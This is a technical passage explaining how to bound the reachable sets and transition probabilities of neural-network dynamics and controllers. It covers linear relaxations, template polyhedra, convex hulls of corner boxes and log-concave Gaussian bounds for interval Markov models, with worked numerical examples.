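Fast-Lin's parallel lines lost to CROWN's adaptive ones on classifiers, but parallel bounds have returned in recent work on moving systems. If every unstable neuron has the lower slope u/(u − l), the sign of a weight no longer affects the slope, only the constant. The upper and lower bounds on the whole network then share one matrix:

f(x) = Ax + c + e, with e in a fixed box.

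For the worked network, f₁ lies between 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ and 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25, and f₂ lies between 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.25 and 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂. The overall ranges are [0, 1.25] and [−0.25, 1], the same as with slope 0. They match because l and u have equal magnitude in this example. In general, the restriction makes the bounds somewhat looser.

In exchange, the enclosure of the outputs has a simple form, a linear image of the region with a small box added. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, use this form to follow a system over many steps. Their software, DiffReach, requires CROWN to use the same slope in both bounds. The result, Ax + c + e with e in a small box, is a linear Taylor model, the "polynomial plus error interval" form that existing tools use for differential equations. For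 the next step, the software inserts this expression into the network and treats x and e as the new inputs, each in its own box. This preserves the connections between state variables from one step to the next, which would be lost if the outputs were enclosed in a plain box at every step.

Shen and Chou compared this with running CROWN over all the time steps at once, on a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons. Joint propagation gave slightly tighter sets, but their method was about a hundred times faster. Refinement tightened the sets more than joint propagation did. In one test, splitting the input set into eight parts reduced the volume of the enclosure from 91.94 to 27.56, and 20 iterations of gradient-based refinement brought it to 18.18.

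An interval Markov model has less need of such chaining because each step starts from a whole region, so relaxation errors from one step do not enter the linear bounds of the next. It needs a good enclosure of each region's image after a single step, which can be built as a convex hull from the four linear functions in the worked example.

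## Enclosing the image of a region, 2020 to 2022

The linear functions in the worked example bound each output separately at each input, but bounds on transition probabilities require a set that contains every output from the region. Edoardo Bacci and David Parker, at the University of Birmingham, had already built such sets to verify neural network controllers. They later used exact optimisation, which gives tight sets but takes much more computation than linear bounds.

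### Boxes and template polyhedra for controllers

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error which action to take in each state, and the learned rule is called its policy. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies policies in which a network scores each action and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The equations of motion are known and have no noise. Randomness comes from faults, which in the experiments give each action a 20 per cent chance of executing twice.

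The MOSAIC algorithm follows boxes of states forward in time. For each box, it determines which actions the policy takes by bounding the action scores with Ehlers's triangle relaxation. If the bounds do not show whether a given action has the highest score throughout the box, the algorithm halves the box and repeats the check. Interval arithmetic then maps each piece to a new box for each possible fault outcome, and these boxes become states of the finite model. The fault probabilities are fixed numbers, so an ordinary Markov decision process suffices. The adversary only chooses which piece of a box the system is in, and the worst choice gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

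The number of boxes grows quickly. For a pendulum with two state variables and a horizon of seven steps, the model had about 160,000 states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the computation took roughly 50 minutes. Boxes also fit badly around sets that stretch along a diagonal, and the empty space they include carries over to the next step.

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, replaced the boxes with template polyhedra. A template is a finite list Δ of directions, chosen in advance. For a set S and a direction δ, let

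ρ(δ) = max over y in S of δ·y.

The value ρ(δ) is how far S extends in the direction δ. The template polyhedron of S consists of all points y with δ·y ≤ ρ(δ) for every δ in Δ. Its faces point in the directions in Δ, and only their positions depend on S. In two dimensions, the directions (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) give the bounding box. Adding the four diagonals (±1, ±1) gives an octagon.

Each direction requires a separate maximisation over the outputs of the network. Bacci and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU with input z and output h gets a variable s that is 0 or 1, and M is a constant larger than any value the neuron can take:

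0 ≤ h − z ≤ Ms,

0 ≤ h ≤ M(1 − s).

If s = 0, the first line forces h = z and the second forces h ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. If s = 1, then h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The encoding describes the ReLU exactly, so the solver finds the true maximum instead of a bound on it. But the number of on-off patterns the solver may have to search grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

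In the worked network, the choice of template changes the enclosed area by a factor of two. The network leaves (x₁, x₂) unchanged when x₁ ≥ x₂ and sends every other point to the diagonal, so its image of the unit square is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which has area 0.5. The smallest box containing this triangle is the whole unit square, with area 1. An octagon also includes the constraint y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, which removes the half of the square above the diagonal and leaves exactly the triangle.

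Adding directions to a template does not always help. Bacci and colleagues consider a car that follows another at a safe distance, with a policy that either speeds up or slows down. Rectangles bound the position of each car separately, which bounds the distance between them only loosely, so the enclosure soon includes a crash. Octagons bound the distance directly, but the enclosing sets keep moving down the road and never converge. A custom template that bounds the distance but not the absolute position leads to a set that contains no crash and that the system can never leave, which proves that the policy is safe for unlimited time.

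### Probability intervals for a random policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Bacci and Parker extended the method to these policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The last layer of the network gives a score zᵢ for each of k actions, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

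pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)).

For each polyhedron of states, the method solves 2k mixed-integer programs, to find the minimum lᵢ and the maximum uᵢ of each score. The probability pⱼ rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its upper bound therefore comes from setting zⱼ to uⱼ and the other scores to their minima:

pⱼ ≤ exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + Σ over i ≠ j of exp(lᵢ)).

Swapping the minima and maxima gives the lower bound. For two actions whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each probability lies between 0.269 and 0.731.

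The formula printed in the paper has 1 − lᵢ where it should have lᵢ. In this example, it would give an upper bound of 0.5, which is too low because scores of 1 and 0 give a probability of 0.731. This may only be a misprint, but if the software used the same formula, its results would not be guaranteed bounds.

Even the correct formula can be loose because it treats the scores as independent. If the two scores are always equal, both probabilities are 0.5, but the formula still gives the interval [0.269, 0.731]. With two actions, bounding the difference z₁ − z₂ could avoid this, since the probabilities depend only on that difference.

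Each action leads to a new polyhedron of states, and the intervals bound the probability of taking that action. The result is an interval Markov decision process in which the adversary chooses the action probabilities. To keep the intervals narrow, the method splits any polyhedron on which some action's interval is wider than a set limit. It splits along the template's directions, so the pieces remain template polyhedra.

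Bacci and Parker tested the method on the car-following problem over a horizon of seven steps. The table gives upper bounds on the probability of failure for two interval limits. It gives the numbers of polyhedra and the times only for the stricter limit.

| Template | Polyhedra | Minutes | Failure bound, limit 0.33 | Failure bound, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 11,334 | 176 | 0.040 | 0.17 |
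| Octagons | 7,609 | 152 | 0.031 | 0.12 |
| Custom | 6,710 | 113 | 0.038 | 0.16 |

Octagons gave the lowest bounds, and the custom template took the least time at the stricter limit. The limit affected the bounds far more than the template did. Bacci and Parker also tried to shrink the model by reusing an earlier polyhedron whenever it contained a new one. At the stricter limit, this shortened the computation but raised the bound for the custom template from 0.038 to 0.47. The larger polyhedron includes states that the system could not have reached by that path, and some of them are close to a crash.

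Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, divide the state space into small units before training and train the network on these units instead of on individual states. One evaluation of the network then gives the action probabilities for a whole unit, so they don't need to bound the scores. In their experiments, this gave tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method. The method requires control over the training, so it cannot verify a policy that has already been trained in the usual way.

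All of these methods use the enclosing sets as the states of the model. This works because each step has only a few random outcomes. With Gaussian noise, the next state can land anywhere, so no bounded set contains every possible next state. The model then needs a fixed partition and, for every region and action, an enclosure of the network's output before the noise. With 10,000 regions and three actions, that means 30,000 enclosures. Solving several mixed-integer programs for each would take a long time, and the mixed-integer encoding only handles ReLU networks. Linear bounds are much faster to compute and also work for sigmoid and tanh.

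### The convex hull of the corner boxes

In March 2022, Adams and colleagues combined linear bounds with interval Markov decision processes. Their first proposition turns these bounds into a single enclosing set and is easiest to state when the noise is independent in each coordinate.

Let the region q be a box in n dimensions with corners v₁, …, v_N, where N = 2ⁿ. Let L(x) = Ax + a and U(x) = Bx + b be linear bounds on f, so that L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in q. For each corner vᵢ, let Hᵢ be the box of all points y with L(vᵢ) ≤ y ≤ U(vᵢ). Then the image of q under f lies in the convex hull of H₁, …, H_N.

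To prove this, take any x in q. It is a weighted average of the corners,

x = λ₁v₁ + … + λ_N v_N,

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and sum to 1. Since L and U are linear functions plus constants, they preserve weighted averages:

L(x) = Σ λᵢL(vᵢ) and U(x) = Σ λᵢU(vᵢ).

So the box between L(x) and U(x) is the same weighted average of the corner boxes. The output y = f(x) lies somewhere in this box. Suppose that in the first coordinate it is a fraction t₁ of the way from the lower to the upper side, in the second coordinate a fraction t₂, and so on. In each corner box Hᵢ, let yᵢ be the point at the same fractions. Then

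y = λ₁y₁ + … + λ_N y_N,

so y is a weighted average of points in the corner boxes and lies in their convex hull.

Conversely, any average of points yᵢ from the corner boxes with weights λᵢ lies between L(x) and U(x), where x is the average of the corners with the same weights. Every point of the hull is therefore an output that the linear bounds allow for some x in the region, so L and U alone cannot justify a smaller set.

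Mapping only the corners was unsound for the V-shaped network, whose output is (x₁, |x₁|). The proposition also uses the corners of the region, but it evaluates the linear bounds there instead of the network. With lower slopes of 0, the corner boxes for the V are [−1, 0] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Their hull is the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], which contains the whole V and a large area outside it. Some of this extra area is unavoidable, since any convex set containing the V must include the triangle between its arms.

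### The three sets in the worked example

For the worked network, the linear bounds on the unit square were

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ f₁ ≤ 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.25,

0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.25 ≤ f₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂.

Evaluating them at the four corners gives these boxes:

| Corner of the region | True output | Range of f₁ | Range of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | [0, 0.25] | [−0.25, 0] |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
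| (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | [0.5, 0.5] | [0.5, 0.5] |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | [1, 1.25] | [0.75, 1] |

The box for (0, 1) is a single point because both bounds are exact there. The input (1, 0.5), halfway between the corners (1, 0) and (1, 1), provides a check on the proof. Averaging their boxes gives [0.75, 1.125] × [0.375, 0.75]. Substituting (1, 0.5) into the linear bounds gives the same box, which contains the true output, (1, 0.5).

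The convex hull of the four boxes has seven corners: (0, −0.25), (0.25, −0.25), (1, 0), (1.25, 0.75), (1.25, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The edge from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is also an edge of the true image. The extra area lies below and to the right of the triangle.

The simplest enclosure is the bounding box of the hull, [0, 1.25] × [−0.25, 1]. It discards all information about how the two outputs vary together.

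| Set | Area |
|---|---|
| True image | 0.5 |
| Convex hull of the corner boxes | 0.8125 |
| Bounding box of the hull | 1.5625 |

The hull is about 1.6 times as large as the true image, and the bounding box about 3.1 times. Much of the difference lies above the diagonal, where f₂ > f₁, but the network never produces such outputs because f₁ − f₂ is never negative. If a small obstacle were centred at (0.2, 0.8), the bounding box would allow an output at its centre, while the hull would keep the output at least 0.42 away. With little noise, the upper bound on the collision probability could therefore be close to 1 using the box and close to 0 using the hull.

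Template directions can tighten the enclosure further without integer programming. If we add f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ to the network as extra outputs and substitute backward from them, we get 0 ≤ f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ f₁ − f₂ ≤ 1. Together with the bounding box, these inequalities form an octagon with area 0.875, slightly larger than the hull. Both sets are sound, so their intersection is too. The bounds on the sum cut two small triangles off the hull, leaving an area of 0.75.

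### Correlated noise

Adams and colleagues state the proposition in changed coordinates because they need the probability that Gaussian noise lands in a box. If the noise is independent in each coordinate, this probability is a product of one-dimensional probabilities, each with a standard formula. The probability does not factor this way when the noise is correlated, as when gusts of wind tend to push a vehicle forwards and sideways at the same time.

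The solution is to measure the state along the natural axes of the noise. The covariance matrix can be written as C = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. Let

T = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ and z = Tx.

The matrix Vᵀ rotates the axes, and Λ^(−1/2) divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. The noise in z then has covariance TCTᵀ = I, the identity matrix, so its coordinates are independent and each has variance 1. The division requires every variance to be positive, so Adams and colleagues assume in the journal version that the noise is non-degenerate, meaning it acts in every direction.

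Regions must now be boxes in the z coordinates. In the original coordinates, they are boxes rotated to align with the noise. The covariance is the same for every action, so one grid works for all actions.

The network has to change too. In the new coordinates, one step takes z to

g(z) = T f(T⁻¹z),

plus the noise, and the linear bounds must hold for g. Multiplying the bounds on f by T would not work, because negative entries of T reverse inequalities. One could repair this by choosing the upper or lower bound on each output according to the sign, but the result would often be loose. It is better to absorb the two matrices into the network. If W is the weight matrix of the first layer, it becomes WT⁻¹, and the weights and constants of the last layer are multiplied by T on the left. The network has as many neurons as before, and backward substitution can cancel terms before it relaxes anything.

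For example, suppose the noise has variance 0.025 in each coordinate and covariance 0.015 between them. Its natural axes are the two diagonals, with standard deviations of 0.2 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), so

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/(0.2√2) and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/(0.1√2).

The first output of g is then (f₁ + f₂)/(0.2√2). In the worked network, the h₁ terms in f₁ + f₂ cancel, so the bounds on this output are exact. Adding the separate bounds on f₁ and f₂ instead would leave a gap of 1 in the sum at the input (1, 0). This gap is about 3.5 standard deviations of the noise in this direction, large enough to make the resulting probability bounds nearly useless.

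The theorem requires every goal and obstacle to be a union of regions, but an upright rectangular obstacle is not a union of the tilted boxes that the rotation produces. One would have to enclose the obstacle in a slightly larger tilted shape and replace each goal with a slightly smaller one. Adams and colleagues did not have this problem in their experiments because all their covariance matrices were diagonal, so T only rescaled the axes.

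### Cost and shared slopes

The hull can have many corners. An n-dimensional region has 2ⁿ corners, and each corner box can have another 2ⁿ, which makes up to 4ⁿ candidate points.

| Dimensions | Corner boxes | Candidate points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Some candidates coincide or lie inside the hull. In the worked example, the 16 candidates include 12 different points, of which only seven are corners of the hull. But identifying the corners also takes computation, and the method repeats it for every region and action. With 10,000 regions and three actions in five dimensions, there are about 31 million candidates. The bounding box avoids the enumeration because a direct formula gives the minimum and maximum of each linear bound over the region. It also requires storing only 2n numbers.

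Shared slopes, which give f(x) = Ax + c + e with e in a fixed box E, offer a compromise between the two. The corner boxes are then copies of E, all the same size, centred on different points. Their convex hull is

Aq + c + E,

which means every sum of a point Ax with x in q, the constant c and a point of E. One can store this set as the region, the matrix A, the vector c and the sides of E, without listing any corners.

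It is also easy to find how far the set extends in any direction δ. If the region has centre m and half-widths r, the maximum of δ·y over the set is

δ·(Am + c) + |Aᵀδ|·r + max over e in E of δ·e.

The amount of computation grows with n² instead of 4ⁿ. Enclosing this set in a template polyhedron therefore takes one short calculation per direction, while the earlier method needs a mixed-integer program.

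For the worked network, the shared matrix A has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), c is zero, and E is [0, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0]. The matrix maps the unit square to a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.75, 0.25), (1, 1) and (0.25, 0.75). Adding E gives a set with area 1.0625, compared with 0.8125 for the hull with separate slopes. The extra area is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0.25, 0.75), above the diagonal, where the network has no outputs. Both sets have the same bounding box, so someone who only uses bounding boxes would not notice the extra area.

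Shen and Chou scaled this form to a simulated swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, and followed it through 100 time steps in about 0.2 seconds. On average, the enclosures were 1.37 times as wide in the position coordinates as the range found by simulating 100,000 random starting points. A box in 72 dimensions has more than 10²¹ corners, too many to compute the hull of corner boxes. But Shen and Chou follow one set of starting states and do not divide the state space. An interval Markov model of this swarm would have more than 10²¹ regions even with only two pieces per coordinate. Partitions are feasible only in a few dimensions, where the hull's extra corners are usually manageable and its tighter fit can avoid some of the splitting that a looser set would require.

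## Turning the enclosing set into probability intervals, 2022

Verification then requires the smallest and largest probabilities of landing in each target region as the network's output ranges over the enclosing set. Adams and colleagues bound these probabilities by searching either the convex hull of the corner boxes or the hull's bounding box. Searching the bounding box takes much less computation but gives wider intervals.

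### The probability of landing in a box

Suppose the network's output is the point m, with coordinates m₁, …, mₙ. The noise is independent in each coordinate, with standard deviations σ₁, …, σₙ, and the target is a box that runs from aᵢ to bᵢ in coordinate i. The next state lands in the target only if every coordinate lands in its own interval. Because the coordinates are independent, the probabilities multiply:

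G(m) = p₁(m₁) × … × pₙ(mₙ),

pᵢ(mᵢ) = ½ [erf((bᵢ − mᵢ)/(σᵢ√2)) − erf((aᵢ − mᵢ)/(σᵢ√2))].

The error function erf(t) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(−s²) from s = 0 to s = t, and standard numerical libraries include it. If the noise is correlated, the change of coordinates from the previous section makes its components independent with every σᵢ equal to 1, and the same formula applies in the new coordinates. Cauchi and colleagues derived the formula for linear systems, but it also holds for networks because it depends on the dynamics only through the mean m.

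The target has to be a box in these coordinates. *Correct-by-construction reach-avoid control of partially observable linear stochastic systems* (2021) points out that Gaussian integrals over regions of general shape have no closed formula, and it uses interval models so that its controllers remain valid despite numerical error in the integrals.

For the worked network, let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. From a mean of 0, the probability of landing between 0 and 1 is ½[erf(√2) − erf(0)] = ½ × 0.9545, or 0.4772. The other values needed below come from the same formula:

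| Mean | Probability of landing in [0, 1] | Probability of landing in [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.3023 | 0.0062 |
| 0 | 0.4772 | 0.0227 |
| 0.5 | 0.6827 | 0.1573 |
| 1 | 0.4772 | 0.4772 |
| 1.25 | 0.3023 | 0.6247 |

### Log-concavity and the maximum

G flattens out far from the target, so it is not concave. If it were, its largest value over the hull would be easy to find. A concave function's value at the midpoint of two points is never less than the average of its values at those points. In one coordinate of the example, the probability of landing in [0, 1] is 0.4772 from a mean of 1 and about 0.00003 from a mean of 3. These average 0.239, but the probability from a mean of 2 is only 0.0227.

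A weaker property does hold. For any two means m and m′ and any λ from 0 to 1,

G(λm + (1 − λ)m′) ≥ G(m)^λ G(m′)^(1−λ).

A function with this property is called log-concave, because the inequality means that log G is concave. In the example, the geometric mean of 0.4772 and 0.00003 is about 0.004, which is indeed below 0.0227.

Cauchi and colleagues prove the inequality one coordinate at a time. A state with mean m lands in [a, b] exactly when the noise falls in [a − m, b − m], so averaging two means averages the endpoints of their noise intervals. Prékopa's 1971 theorem on log-concave measures implies that the Gaussian probability of the averaged interval is at least the geometric mean of the original two probabilities, with the same weights. This proves the inequality for each pᵢ. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so the inequality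 also holds for G.

Maximising log G over the hull is then a convex optimisation problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. If the hull contains the target's centre, the maximum is at the centre and no search is necessary. Otherwise it lies on the boundary of the hull, and Adams and colleagues suggest using gradient descent to find it.

Such a search usually stops close to the maximum rather than exactly at it. The value at the stopping point is then slightly too low to serve as an upper bound, but log-concavity also provides a way to correct it. A concave function lies below each of its tangents, so for any stopping point m* and any mean m,

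log G(m) ≤ log G(m*) + s·(m − m*),

where s is the gradient of log G at m*. The right-hand side is linear in m, so its maximum over the hull is at a corner. Evaluating it at the corners gives a sound upper bound, however early the search stopped.

For the target [1, 2] × [0, 1] in the worked example, the centre (1.5, 0.5) lies outside the hull, and the probability is highest on the edge from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.75). At the point (1.2, 0.6) on that edge, the probability is 0.6006 × 0.6731 = 0.4043. The tangent there gives a proven upper bound of 0.4044 over the whole hull.

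### The minimum at a corner

Minimising a log-concave function is not a convex problem, because the function can have many local minima with different values. But Adams and colleagues show in their Lemma 1 that only the corners of the hull need to be checked. They derive this from a general theorem on convex functions, though it also follows in two steps from the inequality above.

Let v₁, v₂, … be the corners of the hull. Any point m in the hull is a weighted average of them, with weights λ₁, λ₂, … that are not negative and sum to 1. Applying the log-concavity inequality repeatedly gives

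G(m) ≥ G(v₁)^λ₁ × G(v₂)^λ₂ × …

The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the corner values, and a mean cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. So G(m) is at least the smallest corner value.

In the linear case, Cauchi and colleagues had also searched the edges and faces of the image for the minimum. They used the gradient to find candidate points, which required solving systems of nonlinear equations. The lemma makes that part of the search unnecessary.

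The lemma also makes it unnecessary to identify which candidate points are corners of the hull. A candidate inside the hull cannot have a lower value than the lowest corner, so including it does not change the minimum.

### The bounding-box shortcut

The hull still requires a separate optimisation for each pair of regions and each action. Cauchi and colleagues' run with 2,601 regions took roughly 0.4 milliseconds per pair. At that rate, a model with 10,000 regions and seven actions would take about three and a half days.

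Theorem 1 of Adams and colleagues replaces these optimisations with a direct rule. In one coordinate, the probability of landing in an interval depends only on the distance between the mean and the interval's centre, and it falls as that distance grows. When the mean can lie anywhere in a box, its coordinates can be chosen independently, so the product of the probabilities is largest when each coordinate is as close as possible to its interval's centre and smallest when each is as far as possible.

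Let the bounding box of the hull run from ľᵢ to ûᵢ in coordinate i, and let cᵢ be the centre of the target in that coordinate. The upper bound on the probability is G at the point whose coordinate i is

- cᵢ, if cᵢ lies between ľᵢ and ûᵢ,
- otherwise, whichever of ľᵢ and ûᵢ is nearer to cᵢ.

The lower bound is G at the point whose coordinate i is whichever of ľᵢ and ûᵢ is farther from cᵢ.

Both results are exact for the bounding box, so the only new error comes from replacing the hull with the box. They are sound because enlarging a set can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum. Computing both bounds in n dimensions requires evaluating 2n one-dimensional probabilities, with no search. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, still describe this coordinate-by-coordinate method as the state of the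 art. However, they use a different finite model to avoid some of the looseness from multiplying the bounds.

The rule for the farthest point also speeds up the minimum over the hull. Every corner of the hull is a corner of one of the boxes Hᵢ, so the minimum over the hull is the smallest of the minima over these boxes. The farthest-point rule gives each of those minima directly. An n-dimensional region therefore needs only 2ⁿ evaluations of G instead of up to 4ⁿ. For the target [0, 1] × [0, 1], whose centre is (0.5, 0.5), the worked example needs four evaluations:

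| Corner of the region | Corner box | Farthest point | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | [0, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0] | (0, −0.25) | 0.144 |
| (1, 0) | [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5] | (1, 0) | 0.228 |
| (0, 1) | the point (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.466 |
| (1, 1) | [1, 1.25] × [0.75, 1] | (1.25, 1) | 0.144 |

The lower bound from the hull is therefore 0.144.

### The intervals in the worked example

The starting region is again the unit square. The network's true image is a triangle, which is convex, so the lemma also gives the exact minimum over it from its three corners. The table compares the transition intervals from the true image, the hull and the bounding box, [0, 1.25] × [−0.25, 1], for three targets. The figures are rounded to the nearest thousandth, whereas a verifier would round outwards.

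| Target | True image | Convex hull | Bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] × [0, 1] | [0.228, 0.466] | [0.144, 0.466] | [0.091, 0.466] |
| [1, 2] × [0, 1] | [0.011, 0.326] | [0.007, 0.404] | [0.007, 0.426] |
| [−1, 0] × [1, 2] | [0.001, 0.025] | [0.001, 0.025] | [0.000, 0.228] |

In the first row, the system stays in the starting region. The upper bound is the same for all three sets because the network can output (0.5, 0.5), the centre of the target. The lower bounds differ because the sets extend different distances from the centre. The true outputs farthest from it are the triangle's corners, each with a probability of 0.4772² = 0.228. The linear bounds also allow the output (0, −0.25), where the relaxation has lowered the second coordinate by 0.25, and this reduces the probability to 0.4772 × 0.3023 = 0.144. The bounding box also contains (1.25, −0.25), which is 0.75 from the centre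 in both coordinates and has a probability of 0.3023² = 0.091. The hull excludes this point because an output with a first coordinate of 1.25 must have a second coordinate of at least 0.75.

For the target to the right, [1, 2] × [0, 1], most of the loss is in the upper bound. The best true output, (1, 0.5), has probability 0.4772 × 0.6827 = 0.326. The relaxation allows first coordinates above 1, which raises the maximum over the hull to 0.404. The bounding box adds the point (1.25, 0.5), which raises the maximum further, to 0.6247 × 0.6827 = 0.426. The hull and the box give the same lower bound because both have the worst point, (0, −0.25), as a corner.

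The third target lies diagonally above and to the left of the starting region, on the side where the network has no outputs. The hull adds no error for this target, but the box makes the upper bound about nine times too high. Among the network's true outputs, (0.5, 0.5), on the diagonal, has the highest probability, 0.1573² = 0.025. The box also contains the point (0, 1), which touches the target and has a probability of 0.228.

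The octagon constraints from the previous section tighten some of these intervals. The bound f₁ + f₂ ≥ 0 excludes (0, −0.25), and f₁ + f₂ ≤ 2 excludes (1.25, 1). Intersecting the hull with these constraints raises the lower bound for staying from 0.144 to 0.189 and the lower bound for moving right from 0.007 to the exact value of 0.011. Neither upper bound changes.

A large part of the width comes from the size of the region rather than the relaxation, so better bounds on the network cannot remove it. Even with the exact image, the interval for staying is 0.238 wide, compared with 0.322 for the hull and 0.375 for the box.

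A given relaxation error matters more when the noise is small. Shifting the mean by a distance d in one coordinate changes that coordinate's probability by at most about 0.4d/σ, because a Gaussian density is never higher than about 0.4/σ. The relaxation error of 0.25 in the example is half a standard deviation, but it would be two and a half if the standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5. The true lower bound for staying would then be 0.25, but the hull would give only 0.003, and the box less than 0.0001. Systems with little noise therefore need tighter enclosures, or smaller regions, than noisy ones.

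### Grouping targets, and when to keep the hull

With the bounding box, many targets share the same nearest and farthest points. If a target lies entirely below the box in some coordinate, its centre does too, so the box's lower end is nearest and its upper end is farthest in that coordinate. The reverse holds for targets entirely above the box. Only targets whose interval overlaps the box in that coordinate need individual treatment.

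In an appendix to the preprint, Adams and colleagues use this to sort the targets into groups. In each coordinate, they merge all the grid intervals below the box into one, merge all those above it into another, and keep each overlapping interval separate. Suppose a two-dimensional grid has 100 intervals per side and the box overlaps four of them in each coordinate, which leaves six intervals per coordinate, or 36 groups. Sixteen of these groups each contain one target, which overlaps the box. The other 20 contain the remaining 9,984 targets, and the algorithm finds the nearest and farthest points only once for each group. It still evaluates G for every target, because the targets' own edges differ, but each evaluation takes just a few error function calls.

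Later work with the same rule shows the saving. *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) extended the rule to models whose variance is also uncertain. Its first model of a car had 20,482 states and seven actions, giving about 2.9 billion combinations of start, action and target. For the models that include a network, computing the transition probabilities took about five minutes on ten processor threads, including writing the results to files. Computing the linear relaxations of the networks took about seven hours, so the bottleneck had moved from the probabilities to the network bounds.

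In their experiments, Adams and colleagues took the lower bound from the corners of the hull whenever the target overlapped the enclosure, and used the box for all other bounds. They report that this gave a good balance between precision and computation, but they did not measure each choice separately. The worked example, where using the hull raises the lower bound for staying from 0.091 to 0.144, suggests why this helps. A target that overlaps the enclosure is often one of the most likely places for the system to land, so its lower bound can account for much of the guaranteed probability. For a distant target, both lower bounds are usually close to zero, so using the hull makes little difference.

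The minimum over the hull can also be computed from its corners alone, whereas the maximum generally requires an iterative search. If the regions are small and the network doesn't stretch them much, few targets overlap the enclosure, so the extra work for the lower bounds is modest. The printed algorithm's overlap test has a union sign where there should be an intersection sign. Read literally, the algorithm would use the hull for every lower bound, which is slower but still sound.

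Using the box for every upper bound gives looser results when the outputs are strongly correlated. For the diagonal target, it gives 0.228 instead of 0.025. The tangent bound could tighten these bounds without a search. For the diagonal target, one tangent at (0.5, 0.5) gives the exact maximum over the hull, because the tangent function is constant along the diagonal edge and lower everywhere else in the hull. A poorly placed tangent can give a worse bound than the box, but the verifier can compute both and keep the smaller.

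### Leaving the safe set

The outside state is not a box, so the formula for G does not apply to it directly, and its interval has to come from the probability of remaining in the safe set X. With u as the outside state, Reed and colleagues write the bounds in the form

P̌(q, a, u) = 1 − max over x in q of T(X | x, a),

P̂(q, a, u) = 1 − min over x in q of T(X | x, a).

The maximum and minimum swap because the system is least likely to leave from the point where it is most likely to stay. In practice, a verifier uses an upper bound in place of the maximum and a lower bound in place of the minimum. If X is a box in the noise coordinates, the same rules apply with X treated as one large target.

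Suppose X is the square [−1, 2] × [−1, 2], which consists of nine unit squares with the starting region in the middle. The probability of staying between −1 and 2 in one coordinate is 0.9973 from a mean of 0.5, 0.9772 from a mean of 0 or 1, and 0.9332 from a mean of −0.25 or 1.25. Multiplying the appropriate pairs gives these intervals:

| Enclosing set | Remaining in X | Leaving X |
|---|---|---|
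| True image | [0.955, 0.995] | [0.005, 0.045] |
| Convex hull | [0.912, 0.995] | [0.005, 0.088] |
| Bounding box | [0.871, 0.995] | [0.005, 0.129] |

Treating X as a single target gives a much tighter upper bound on the probability of leaving it. With the bounding box, this bound is 0.129. Adding up the lower bounds for the nine squares instead gives only 0.110, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper bound of 0.890. The sum is so low because each square's lower bound is calculated using the network output least favourable to that square, which differs from square to square. But the network gives only one output at a time, and an output far from one square is often close to another.

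The misprinted formulas in the March 2022 preprint by Adams and colleagues, with the outside state in place of X, give the wrong column of the table. With the bounding box, they would give a probability of leaving between 0.871 and 0.995, although the true probability never exceeds 0.045. The version published in *IEEE Control Systems Letters* has the correct set.

If the noise is correlated, the tilted grid cannot fill an upright rectangular X exactly, so Cauchi and colleagues use two grids. An outer grid that covers X gives an upper bound on the probability of staying, and an inner grid that fits inside X gives a lower bound. For each grid, they add the values of G for all the boxes at the same mean and then optimise the sum over the mean, which avoids combining different outputs.

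The paper proposes to optimise this sum with the same convex methods as before, but a sum of log-concave functions is not always log-concave. The probability of landing in a convex set is log-concave in the mean, so the method works if the boxes together form a convex set. Boxes that follow a slanted border form a staircase, which is not convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A search could then stop at a local maximum below the global one, and the minimum need not be at a corner. One simple way to keep the bounds sound is to use a large box that contains X for the upper bound on staying, and a box that fits inside X for the lower bound. Both probabilities then have the product form of G, though the interval for leaving may be wider.

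## Splitting regions, and what the 2022 experiments guaranteed

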